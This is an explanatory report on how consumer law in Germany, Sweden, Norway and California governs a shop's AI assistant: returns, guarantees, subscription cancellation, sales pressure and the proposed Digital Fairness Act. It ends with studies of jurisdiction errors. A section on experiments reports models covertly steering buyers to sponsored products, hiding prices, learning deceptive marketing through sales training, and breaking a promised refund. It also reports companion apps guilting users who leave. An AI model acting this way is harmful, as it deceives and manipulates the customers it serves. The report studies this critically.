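The proposed Digital Fairness Act would remove much of this variety. It would require a termination button for every online subscription, according to The Next Web's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Under Article 20, traders would have to remind customers before a free trial ends and get their active acceptance before charging them (Nordqvist, *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid*, 2026). Later articles cover reminders before automatic renewals. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, any breach of these duties would automatically count as an unfair practice, so an authority would not have to show that the breach distorted anyone's decisions.

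Under current law, a free trial can turn into a paid plan without a second confirmation. In *Sofatutor* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a customer who signs up for such a trial generally has one right of withdrawal, which starts at sign-up. She gets another when the paid period begins only if the trader had not told her clearly that the plan would start to cost money. So if the shop offers a free first month, the assistant would be wrong to promise every customer a 14-day withdrawal period from the first charge.

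Customers may also want a person to handle the cancellation. According to the European Parliament's summary, the 2023 directive that introduced the withdrawal function gives consumers a right to human intervention where a trader uses chatbots, but only for financial services. This right would matter if the shop also sold credit at a distance. For the cloud plan, a general right to reach a human depends on the Digital Fairness Act.

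### Cancelling a subscription in the United States

The FTC tried to set a national standard in 2024 with its "click to cancel" rule. According to Lerman Senter's *Click to Cancel Rule Vacated Ahead of July 14th Deadline*, the rule would have required sellers to disclose the terms of an automatic renewal, obtain express informed consent and provide a simple way to cancel. It would also have barred sellers from making a customer talk to a live or virtual representative, including a chatbot, to cancel unless the customer had used one to sign up.

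The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the whole rule in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect. It did so because the FTC had skipped a preliminary regulatory analysis that the FTC Act requires, according to Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur*. The judges did not hold that a rule of this kind would be unlawful, so the FTC can try again.

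On 11 March 2026 the FTC asked for comments on whether and how to amend its negative option rule, with a deadline of 13 April, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). The process is at an early stage and puts no new duties on traders. The rule that the court's decision restored dates from 1973 and covers only prenotification plans, as Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* explains. In such a plan, a seller announces each shipment and sends it unless the customer declines, as book clubs used to do. The cloud plan works differently, so the 1973 rule doesn't cover it.

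A federal statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA), still covers the cloud plan. It requires online sellers to disclose the material terms before they collect billing details, obtain express informed consent and offer a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC can go straight to court to seek money for violations. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the agency's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult. An assistant that says "click to cancel was struck down, so we can require a phone call" would therefore be overlooking ROSCA's requirement for a simple way to cancel.

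State laws are more detailed. Roughly 30 states have their own legislation, according to Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026). California's automatic renewal law lets a customer who signed up online cancel entirely online, without steps that obstruct or delay her. The business must give her a prominent link or button, or a ready-made cancellation email to send. A chatbot can be an additional way to cancel, but not the only one.

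California allows the shop to make an offer to keep the customer. If the shop does this online, it must show a prominent "click to cancel" link or button at the same time. The assistant may reply, "We can give you two months at half price, or you can cancel now with this link," but it may not withhold the link until she turns down the discount.

Connecticut tightened its law on 1 July 2026. Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong* (2026), which carries the state attorney general's announcement, lists the new duties. Businesses must send customers an annual reminder of the price, how often the subscription renews and how to cancel. They may no longer require customers to cancel in person or by post. A business with an online platform must offer a clear online option or a dedicated email address for cancelling. If a customer leaves a voicemail with enough information, the business must cancel the renewal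 within one business day. The law exempts banks, insurers, utilities and certain audiovisual content providers, among others, but apparently not a web shop that sells cloud storage.

Connecticut introduced separate rules for AI subscriptions on 1 October 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Connecticut Makes AI's Fine Print a Consumer Protection Issue* (2026), certain providers of generative AI must disclose usage limits, such as caps on tokens (the units of text that models process) or generated images, and whether they may reduce a feature during the subscription. They must also get the customer's written confirmation. Running an AI assistant for its customers does not make the shop such a provider, but selling a plan that includes generative AI might.

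New York City's own click-to-cancel rule took effect on the same day, according to TechSpot's *New York City's click-to-cancel rule takes effect* (2026), so knowing an American customer's state may not be enough to tell which rules apply. A shop can avoid most of the work of sorting customers by location if it lets everybody cancel in a few clicks, though the reminders and notice periods would still differ.

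### Answers for the four customers

The table assumes that each customer bought an ordinary, unengraved phone online in her home country, that day 10 is counted from delivery, and that the phone is 30 months old in December 2026.

| Customer | Day 10: can I return the phone? | Month 30: the phone failed, so what am I owed? | How do I cancel the cloud plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Yes, within 14 days of delivery, even if she has opened it. She may have to pay the return postage. | Usually nothing from the shop, unless a missing update or a concealed fault is involved. She should check the manufacturer's warranty. | With the cancellation button, without logging in, or with a clear written message. Notice is normally one month at most. |
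| Stockholm | Yes, on the same terms. | Free repair or replacement, if she can show that the fault goes back to delivery. The limit is three years. | With a clear message to the shop, subject to fair notice terms in the contract. |
| Oslo | Yes, on much the same terms under Norwegian law. | Free repair or replacement, if she can show that the fault goes back to delivery. The limit is five years. | With a clear message to the shop, subject to fair notice terms in the contract. |
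| Sacramento | Only if the shop's return policy allows it, or if the shop failed to display the policy properly. | Usually nothing, unless a written warranty still runs or she can prove a hidden defect from the time of sale. | Online, through a prominent link or button or a ready-made email. |

In the three European cities, a customer who signed up within the last 14 days can also withdraw from the cloud plan, which may get her more money back than cancelling. The assistant should check when she signed up before it explains the notice period.

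An assistant could easily get the month-30 answer for Oslo wrong by replying, "I'm sorry, but your phone is outside the two-year EU guarantee, so there's nothing we can do. You could try the manufacturer."

Two years is the EU minimum and the German rule, but Norway is not in the EU, and its limit for mobile phones is five years. The assistant's reply also sends the customer to the manufacturer when the shop may owe her a repair. If she believes the reply, she may not complain to the shop in time and could lose her whole claim. Norwegian law requires her to complain to the seller within a reasonable time after she discovers the fault, and a complaint within two months is always soon enough.

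A correct reply would be: "You may still have a claim against us. In Norway you have five years to complain about a fault that a mobile phone had from the start, even if it only showed up later. If your phone had such a fault, we'll repair or replace it for free. I've registered your complaint today. What stopped working, and has the phone been dropped or got wet?"

The assistant should include the sentence about registering the complaint only if the software has actually registered it. The reply also avoids the opposite mistake of telling her that she has a five-year guarantee and will get a new phone. She has five years to complain about a fault for which the shop is liable, but that doesn't guarantee that every phone will work for five years. If the shop's technician finds water inside the case, the shop may owe her nothing.

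## Sales pressure, price claims and unsolicited offers

The assistant that registers the Oslo customer's complaint about her broken phone could also try to sell her a new one, and the shop may have instructed it to. In all four cities, a shop may praise its products and ask customers to buy them. The law differs on how much pressure the shop may apply, what information it may leave out, and when it may contact a customer who has not written first.

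### The European test

Annex I of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive blacklists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. If a message uses one of these practices, nobody has to show that it influenced anyone. Otherwise, an authority must show that the message is misleading or aggressive, or breaches the general standard of professional diligence, and that it would probably lead the average consumer to a decision she would not otherwise make. The Court of Justice reads "decision" broadly and held in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) that it includes entering a shop.

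A message can mislead by stating something false, presenting true facts deceptively or omitting information. It is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to pressure the consumer.

In *Compass Banca* (2024) the Court accepted that even the reasonably observant average consumer may have cognitive biases, though a practice is not unfair merely because it could exploit one. If a message targets a particular group, the test uses an average member of that group. The directive also protects people who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could reasonably foresee the effect on them. Unlike someone reading a poster, a customer may tell the assistant that she is 84 and has never understood what the cloud is. If the assistant then sold her the largest storage plan, the shop would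 struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the effect on her.

### The American tests

The FTC's test for deception is similar. If the seller targets a particular group, such as children or elderly people, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message.

Pressure that involves no deception is harder to challenge. The FTC would have to prove substantial and unavoidable injury, and a customer can usually avoid an assistant's repeated offers by closing the window. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness mentions undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, but its example is the promotion of fraudulent cures to people with cancer, which is far more serious than offering someone a storage plan they don't want.

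Both systems tolerate obvious exaggeration, known in American law as puffery. "You'll love this phone" is puffery because nobody takes it as a fact, whereas "the battery lasts two days" is a factual claim that the shop must be able to support. The distinction is less clear when an assistant is answering an individual customer. "This is the best phone for you" means little on a banner, but a customer who has just told the assistant that she photographs birds at dusk may reasonably take it as advice based on the camera, and a court could treat it as a factual claim.

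California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act also lists forbidden practices, including false statements about price reductions and claims that a transaction gives the customer rights that it does not.

### "We give you 14 days to return it"

That last item on California's list is almost the reverse of one on the EU's blacklist, which forbids traders to present consumers' legal rights as a distinctive feature of their offer. If the assistant tells the customer in Berlin "We give you 14 days to return it", it makes the return period sound like a benefit particular to this shop, and she may choose it over another shop where she would have the same right.

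Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a similar case in 2014, about an online shop that advertised a 14-day money-back guarantee. The court held that such a promise breaks the rule if it gives consumers the impression of a special benefit, even if the shop does not emphasise it. The court allowed the shop's statement that the statutory two-year warranty "of course" applied, because the wording made clear that customers were getting nothing unusual.

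No law in Sacramento gives the customer 14 days, so the shop is offering her something the law doesn't require, and the wording that is safest in Berlin would be false in Sacramento.

| What the assistant writes | Berlin | Sacramento, if the shop's policy allows 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| "We give you 14 days to return it." | Probably blacklisted | Correct |
| "By law, you have 14 days to return it." | Correct | False, because the right comes from the shop's policy |
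| "You can return it until 20 October." | Correct | Correct, if the policy counts the days in the same way |

A shop may advertise whatever it adds to the legal minimum. If it accepts returns for 30 days everywhere, the assistant can tell a customer in Berlin, "You have 14 days by law, and we give you another 16."

### Scarcity, discounts and fees

An assistant may tell a customer that only two phones are left if that is true. If it invents the number, the message is misleading in all four cities. The EU blacklist also bars traders from rushing customers into a decision by falsely claiming that an offer will end very soon. A language model can produce such claims without being told to lie, since sales copy is full of them. The shop can prevent this by letting the assistant mention stock levels and deadlines only when the shop's software supplies them.

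A true claim about a discount can be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. When an EU trader announces a price reduction, it must normally give the lowest price it charged in the previous 30 days. The Court of Justice held in *Aldi Süd* (2024) that the trader must also calculate any percentage discount from that price. Suppose the phone cost €600 all autumn, except for one weekend two weeks ago when it cost €520, and it now costs €540. The assistant cannot offer the customer in Berlin "10% off", because the phone costs more than it did two weeks ago. In California, an advertised former price must have been the prevailing market price within the previous three months, unless the advertisement states when it applied. If the prices there were the same in dollars, the shop could probably advertise the phone as reduced from $600 to $540.

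The EU and California both restrict hidden fees, but they define a complete price differently. In the EU, consumer prices include VAT, and customers do not have to pay charges that the trader failed to disclose before the order. The trader also needs the customer's express consent to any extra, so the assistant cannot add insurance to her basket and wait for her to object. Since July 2024, California has required advertised prices to include all mandatory fees except government taxes and reasonable shipping costs. The assistant may therefore quote the customer in Sacramento $699 before sales tax, but the quoted price must include any compulsory fee, such as a $20 activation fee. The FTC's rule on hidden fees covers only live-event tickets and short-term lodging.

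### Repeated offers and emotional appeals

Suppose a customer declines a cloud plan and the assistant offers it again in its next two replies. The EU blacklist forbids "persistent and unwanted solicitations" by telephone, email or other remote media. In *StWL* (2021), the Court of Justice held that this covers advertisements in an email inbox if they appear often enough and the user has not consented. It is less certain whether the ban covers a chat the customer opened herself, but an authority could still treat the repetition as harassment. American law has no general limit on repeating an offer.

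The blacklist also forbids a trader from telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if she does not buy. A human seller who writes "I'll lose my job if I miss my target" breaks that rule. An assistant that writes it also makes a false statement, which would be a problem in California as well.

Whether other emotional appeals are lawful depends on the circumstances. Suppose the customer in Stockholm says that her mother has just died and that the broken phone held the last pictures of her. "You don't want to lose the next ones as well, so add the cloud plan today" may be sensible advice, but under the directive, knowingly exploiting a specific misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement counts against a trader. The message contains nothing false, and in the United States the FTC would struggle to prove substantial injury from a plan that costs a few dollars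 a month.

### Personalised prices and paid recommendations

An assistant can offer one customer a discount and another the full price because of what it has learned about them. The EU permits this in principle, but a trader must tell consumers before they buy if it used automated decision-making to personalise the price. This rule does not cover prices that change for everybody with demand. Since November 2025, New York has required a notice when an algorithm uses a customer's personal data to set a price, but that law does not cover customers in California.

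Customers know that a shop wants to sell its own stock, but they do not know that a phone maker pays the shop €30 each time the assistant recommends its model. Under the EU blacklist, a trader must clearly disclose when it accepts payment to rank a product higher in search results. A question such as "Which phone under €500 has the best camera?" looks much like a search, and even if a court disagreed, hiding the payment could still be a misleading omission. The FTC applies its deception test to similar conduct. In 2020 it settled a case against LendEDU, a website that described its rankings of financial products as objective while selling places in them.

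### Contacting the customer first

In the EU and Norway, a shop generally needs prior consent to send marketing emails. It may email an existing customer about similar products without it if she was able to refuse easily when the shop collected her address and can do so in every message. US federal law lets a business send marketing emails until the recipient opts out.

Marketing can include requests for feedback. Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 2018 that a customer satisfaction survey counts as advertising, even in an email that also contains an invoice. If the assistant emails the customer in Berlin about her repair and adds "How did we do?", the shop needs her consent to include that question unless the exception for existing customers applies.

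The basic rule for marketing calls by AI voice agents is almost the same in Europe and the US. EU law and Norway's Marketing Control Act both require prior consent for marketing by automated calling systems that work without human intervention, which seems to include a voice agent that dials and talks by itself. In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the federal law on telephone calls, so sales calls that use them generally need prior written consent.

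### Nordic rules that a general EU setting would miss

A sale made by phone can be invalid even if the customer consented to the call. The Consumer Rights Directive lets member states require written confirmation of telephone sales, and Sweden has done so since September 2018. If the shop calls the customer in Stockholm and she says yes, there is no contract until the shop confirms its offer in writing and she accepts in writing after the call ends. Without a contract, she does not have to pay, even if the phone arrives. Norway also requires written acceptance after an uninvited sales call, and Finland introduced a similar rule in 2023. Denmark bans most uninvited sales calls. In Germany, a spoken yes is enough for most products, so a voice agent that uses one script across the EU could record sales in Stockholm that are not valid contracts.

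In Sweden, since July 2020, an online checkout that offers other ways to pay may not list a credit option first or preselect it. The aim is to keep people from borrowing by accident. The rule was written for checkout pages, but an assistant that takes orders does the same job, so it should ask a customer in Stockholm "Would you like to pay by card, by bank transfer or in instalments?" rather than open with "Shall I split that into 12 payments?" Swedish law also requires moderation in the marketing of consumer credit, so the assistant should not present instalments as an easy answer to a customer who has just said she cannot afford a phone.

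In Norway, section 3 of the Marketing Control Act requires a trader to hold documentation for any factual marketing claim when it makes the claim. The EU directive only requires national authorities to have the power to demand evidence. If an assistant that composes its own sales arguments tells the customer in Oslo that the phone survives a two-metre drop, the shop breaks the Norwegian rule unless it already has the test report, even if the claim is true. The FTC similarly requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. Instructing the assistant to state only product facts that appear in the shop's own data would therefore cover both Norway and the United States.

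### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposal of 11 November 2026, COM(2026) 1100, would change several of the EU answers. The 2005 directive remains in force until Parliament and the Council agree on a replacement. The proposal would keep the directive's tests and blacklist, so most of what a shop does to comply today would still be useful.

Article 10 would prohibit traders from designing or operating an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The EU's Digital Services Act already contains a similar ban, but only for online platforms. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the new ban would cover every trader with an online interface. A chat window is presumably such an interface. It is less clear whether a manipulative sentence the model writes there counts as "design", but it may count as "operating" the interface.

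The blacklist would grow to 62 items, including ten dark patterns, according to Dolejš's article *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* on the Czech site CIOtrends. One of them is presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, as in "No thanks, I don't care about my photos". The Next Web mentions false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. The Commission could add more dark patterns without new legislation. The main change for the shop would be that an authority would no longer have to prove how a listed practice affects the average consumer.

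Articles 26 and 27 deal with software that can make contracts for a consumer without human intervention. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, explains that Article 26 covers a retailer's own shopping assistant as well as independent agents. An assistant that only answers questions would fall outside the definition. One that can place orders for the customer would have to ask her, on first use, how much freedom she wants to give it:

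- She confirms every contract.
- She confirms only contracts that meet criteria she sets, such as those above a certain price.
- She confirms nothing, and the agent buys by itself.

She could change her choice at any time. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get her confirmation even if she had chosen full autonomy. The phone maker's €30 would therefore mean that the agent had to wait for her approval before buying. The rule is harder to apply to a shop's ordinary profit on its own goods, which no customer needs to be told about. Article 27 would relax the information duties when both sides of a sale use automated systems.

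The Commission would gain the power to impose its own fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In coordinated cases, the maximum national fine would still have to be at least 4% of turnover. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports that non-EU companies would have to appoint a legal representative in the EU. The Delaware shop would therefore need one. Traders would get 12 months to prepare, which is short for the amount of redesign involved, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Under a timeline cited in *Digitalregeln*, a collection of statements by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), the act would be fully binding by 2030.

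### Criticism of the proposal

Academics and campaigners disagree about how the proposal treats vulnerable people. It would replace "mental or physical infirmity" in the current test with disability, and add any specific misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome this as recognition that anyone can become vulnerable through personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that being vulnerable would no longer be enough. She argues that tiredness, loneliness or money worries can change how a person responds to commercial pressure. Both are partly right, because the bereaved customer in Stockholm would have a better claim to protection than under the present list, but one who is exhausted after an hour of troubleshooting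 probably would not. In May, DSA Observatory (2026) had called for a more direct clause declaring that exploiting digital vulnerability breaches professional diligence.

Domínguez de Olazábal also complains more broadly that consumers would have to protect themselves. The act would mostly require an off switch for addictive features, which can include certain AI interactions. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. She compares the likely result to cookie banners. This criticism applies more to companion chatbots than to an assistant that handles returns, but people could also end up dismissing the choice of autonomy levels in Article 26 the way they dismiss those banners.

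Christoph Busch, the law professor who wrote on AI agents for the think tank CERRE, calls the act the largest reform of consumer law in 20 years. His main criticism is that the protection against free trials that turn into paid plans would not cover trials that cost a symbolic euro. He praises the rules on agents, but he had called for such rules in August 2025, as MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025) reported, and according to Dolejš the Commission's impact assessment draws on his work. Sibony and colleagues would go further and let the Commission update the whole blacklist, not just the digital part.

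Retailers object to the proposal's cost. In a statement published by EUbusiness, Ecommerce Europe, EuroCommerce and Independent Retail Europe cite their own 2024 study to argue that existing law already covers most dark patterns and needs better enforcement. They also regret that the proposal leaves the 30-day discount rule unchanged. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often prohibits these designs, but points out that they still spread while regulators had to prove unfairness case by case. That is a good argument for a longer blacklist, but a weaker one for the act's other new duties.

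In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, the European consumer organisation BEUC supports the proposal. BEUC put the financial harm from unfair online practices at €7.9 billion a year or more in *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), while the Commission estimates that its measures could save consumers up to €13.7 billion. These figures are not directly comparable. The Commission's includes the value of lost time, which may explain how the savings can exceed the harm.

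### Experiments on models that sell

Researchers have begun to measure how well language models sell and how readily they mislead customers to make a sale. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro ran two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive, using either an ordinary search engine or an assistant that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Sponsored books were picked by 22.4% of people who used the search engine, little more than chance, and by 61.2% of those whose assistant tried to persuade them.

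A "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect. When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, fewer than one person in ten detected the steering. People may take more care over a €600 phone than over a book they receive for taking part. Even so, the result is a problem for laws that rely on disclosure, since a shop could label its paid recommendations correctly and still steer most of its customers. The Digital Fairness Act's requirement to stop and ask for confirmation might work better, but this experiment did not test it.

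*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models behave when their instructions set the company's interest in advertising revenue against the user's interest in a good deal. Most of the models favoured the company in at least some situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative in 83% of cases. GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase the user had already decided on to bring up sponsored options in 94% of cases. Qwen 3 Next concealed prices in an unfavourable comparison in 24%. The models' behaviour also varied with how wealthy the user seemed, which would matter to an authority enforcing the rules on vulnerable consumers. Newer models have since replaced these, so the rates for a shop's own assistant may differ.

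A shop can also make the problem worse by training its assistant to sell. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained two small open models to write product pitches that would appeal to simulated customers. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The customers were language models, so the sales figure may not apply to people. Training for sales could still increase deception, because a reward based only on sales does not penalize false claims that buyers believe.

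In February 2026, the testing company Andon Labs reported a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending machine business for a year, with instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send the money. This is one incident under an extreme instruction, but it is not unusual for a shop to write "maximise revenue" in a system prompt.

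The best evidence on emotional pressure comes from companion apps. De Freitas and colleagues, in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), collected 1,200 farewells from users of six popular apps and found that the apps answered more than a third with tactics such as guilt or hints about what the user would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and annoyance, not enjoyment, caused part of the increase. An assistant that handles cancellations also deals with people trying to leave, although customers have no friendship with it to exploit.

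None of these studies compared customers in different countries, so they cannot show whether a model sells more aggressively to someone in Sacramento than to someone in Berlin. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, studied 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India who discussed public policy, finance or health with a model. The effects differed significantly between the countries, and the researchers warn that results from one place may not hold in another. But the study did not cover shopping or any EU or Nordic country, and it measured how people responded to the model, not whether the model adapted its conduct to their law.

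## How often models apply the wrong country's law

Researchers have mostly used questions about law and public administration to test whether models apply the right country's law. Few of these questions concern consumers.

Suppose the assistant tells the customer in Oslo that her "two-year EU guarantee" has expired. The model may have lacked her location and used its jurisdictional default. It may have had her location but not learned the Norwegian law. Or it may have learned both the German limit of two years and the Norwegian limit of five, but given her the German one. This last error would be a failure of jurisdiction binding, which means matching each legal conclusion to the country whose law produces it.

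The customer sees the same wrong reply in each case, but the shop needs to know the cause. Telling the model that she lives in Oslo corrects a wrong guess about her country but does not fix errors in what the model learned about Norwegian law.

### Questions that name no country

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) measured which country's rules chatbots assume by default. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", that named no country, statute or agency. Four American and three Chinese models answered each prompt in English and in Mandarin Chinese.

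The researchers also varied the system prompt. They gave the models no instruction, told them to be helpful and answer "directly and concisely", or told them to give only one answer. This produced 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's institutions each answer relied on. A second person also labelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the annotator on 83% of them.

The table combines the results for all seven models. Answers labeled "no single country" compared several countries or stayed general. The remaining answers relied on another country's law.

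| Instruction to the model | English prompt: US rules | English prompt: no single country | Chinese prompt: Chinese rules | Chinese prompt: no single country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 71.7% | 51.0% | 47.9% |
| Be helpful, direct and concise | 25.2% | 73.3% | 45.2% | 53.1% |
| Give only one answer | 74.5% | 8.8% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

The models usually answered English prompts cautiously when they could choose the form of their answer, but when they had to give one answer, they used American rules three times out of four. Only about one in six of these forced answers used the rules of a country other than the United States or China, so a European who writes in English is unlikely to get the right law by chance. Chinese prompts led to Chinese rules about half the time, whichever instruction the models were given.

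Choosing a model from another country would not solve the problem. When they had to give one answer in English, the Chinese models used American rules 81% of the time, compared with 70% for the American models. Individual models did differ, with GPT-5.4 using American rules for 25% of English prompts across all three instructions and Gemini 3 Flash for 54%.

A shop might naturally write "give one clear answer" in its system prompt, because customers asking about a refund don't want a comparison of six countries' laws. But if the shop doesn't also tell the model which country's law applies, the instruction may turn a vague answer into a confident one based on American law.

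A general answer can also mislead if it contains a number. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant who complains about broken heating without naming a place. The model replies that tenants "generally have 30 days" to file a claim, and names no statute or court the tenant could use to check this.

### Why models have a default country

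Wang and Suresh suggest two main causes. Much of the English text on the web comes from the United States, so phrases such as "income tax" often appear near the names of American agencies and laws. A model trained on this text will tend to repeat that pattern. Models may link Chinese text about public institutions to mainland China for the same reason.

The other suggested cause is human feedback. Developers adjust a model after its initial training by having people write or rate answers. If most of these people are American, they may find an answer about American institutions natural and not notice that the question never mentioned the United States.

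The study could not separate these causes. It also could not rule out differences in how the prompts were translated, or hidden instructions from the companies that run the models. Training text seems the stronger explanation of the two, because American raters alone would not easily explain why Chinese models also apply American law in English.

If that explanation is right, the language a customer writes in strongly affects which country's law the model applies. Most Norwegian text about consumer rights presumably concerns Norway, so a question in Norwegian should usually lead to Norwegian law. German and Swedish are less reliable, because Austria and Switzerland also use German and Swedish is also an official language in Finland. English would be the riskiest choice for the customers in Berlin, Stockholm and Oslo. Even the customer in Sacramento could get a general American answer that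 leaves out California's statutes.

These are predictions, since the study covered only English and Chinese. Only two of its 60 prompts concern consumers, one on financial consumer protection and one on complaints and product safety. The prompts also read like textbook headings, whereas a customer's message may mention a price in kroner or a delivery to Oslo. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often a shop's assistant would apply the wrong country's law.

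Wang and Suresh also did not measure whether anyone believed the answers or lost money because of them. They do cite a Canadian business magazine's report of accountants correcting AI tax advice that applied American rules to Canadian taxpayers.

### American answers to everyday questions

*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same habit in leading models' answers to 3,077 English questions that real users had asked chatbots. The models were tested with and without web search. An answer counted as US-biased if the question gave no hint of a country and the model presented American institutions, laws or dollar amounts as if they applied everywhere. The researchers separated questions about facts from questions that call for analysis or advice.

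| Model | Facts, without search | Facts, with search | Analysis, without search | Analysis, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2% | 9.1% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | 21.0% | 9.5% | 20.6% |

Web search reduced the bias only for Gemini. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it roughly doubled the rate, perhaps because a search in English finds many American pages. A shop that adds web search to keep its assistant up to date could therefore make it more likely to cite the wrong country's rules.

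These rates are low compared with those from Wang and Suresh, but the two studies used different kinds of questions. Only about 8% of the questions in *WILDSEEK* were about law, and a model has little opportunity to rely on American law when answering a question about high-protein foods. The rate for questions about refunds could be much higher.

The measure is also imprecise. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, did the scoring, and the two people who labelled a sample to check it often disagreed about US bias. Even after they discussed their differences, their agreement was only 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one example, someone asks for the easiest way to make the most money, and the model suggests Craigslist and DoorDash. It is debatable whether a list of mostly American companies is biased in the same sense as an answer that cites the wrong country's statute.

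### When the model knows the country

*Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) named a city in every question so that models didn't have to guess the location. The researchers took 100 everyday legal problems from Reddit, deleted local terms, and set each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They asked three leading models of late 2024 to identify and summarise a relevant law, and two lawyers compared the summaries with the law's actual text.

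The lawyers found an error in 45% of the answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Some errors were small, such as a reference to the wrong subsection, but serious errors also rose in that order, at 24%, 37% and 46%. The models misdescribed the tenancy act of New South Wales, Sydney's state, every time they cited it. They did much better with Australia's federal employment act, where the error rate was 39%.

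Curran and colleagues suspect that models learn a law less well when fewer web pages discuss it. If so, models may know Norway's laws less well than those of New South Wales, because Norway has fewer people and publishes its laws in a language with far fewer speakers. The tested models are long out of date, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the reason for the differences between places may still apply.

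The British consumer organisation Which? tested finished products instead of the underlying models. In September 2025 its researchers put 40 common questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights to six AI tools, and its experts marked the resulting 228 answers. Perplexity scored highest with 71%, followed by Google's AI Overviews with 70%, Gemini with 69%, Copilot with 68%, ChatGPT with 64% and Meta AI with 55%. These scores combine accuracy with clarity, usefulness and suitable warnings, so they don't show the percentage of answers that were correct.

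None of the legal errors that the organisation published came from American law. The researchers connected from a British address, and some questions mentioned British matters such as ISAs (a type of tax-free savings account), so the tools probably had enough information to identify the country. The errors mostly concerned details of the rules. Copilot wrongly answered that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed. Google's AI Overviews and Meta AI answered that customers could leave any slow broadband contract without a penalty, but this applies only to providers that have signed a voluntary code.

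ChatGPT's answer on travel insurance was closer to a failure of jurisdiction binding. It said insurance was compulsory for visits to Europe's Schengen area, which is true for travellers who need a visa, but British residents generally don't need one. In *Can you trust AI?*, the organisation's article on the test, Laughlin says the tools also commonly overlooked differences within the UK. An assistant that gives the customer in Sacramento a general American answer makes the same kind of mistake.

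OpenAI responded to the test by recommending ChatGPT's search tool, which shows its sources. Showing sources makes an answer easier to check, but the results from Ceron and colleagues suggest that using search would not reliably keep American rules out of the answers.

### The same facts under three countries' laws

*CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that can separate knowledge of a country's law from jurisdiction binding. It covers 55 legal issues, some in consumer law, under the laws of China, California and Germany. Each question describes a situation without hinting at the country. In one, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. Under Chinese law the contract may depend on a guardian's approval, under Californian law the minor may be able to cancel it, and under German law it may need a legal representative's consent.

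The models had three tasks:

- **One country:** the question names a country, and the model chooses the correct conclusion from several options.
- **Combined answer:** each option contains a conclusion for all three countries, and the model chooses the option in which all three are correct.
- **Matching:** the model receives a pool of conclusions and has to assign the right one to each country. An answer counts only if all three are correct.

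| Model | One country | Combined answer | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |

The combined answer is easier than it looks because a model can reject an option as soon as it finds one wrong conclusion, and the options already assign each conclusion to a country. In the matching task, the model has to assign them itself. Yang and colleagues conclude that knowing the rules and matching them to the right country are separate abilities.

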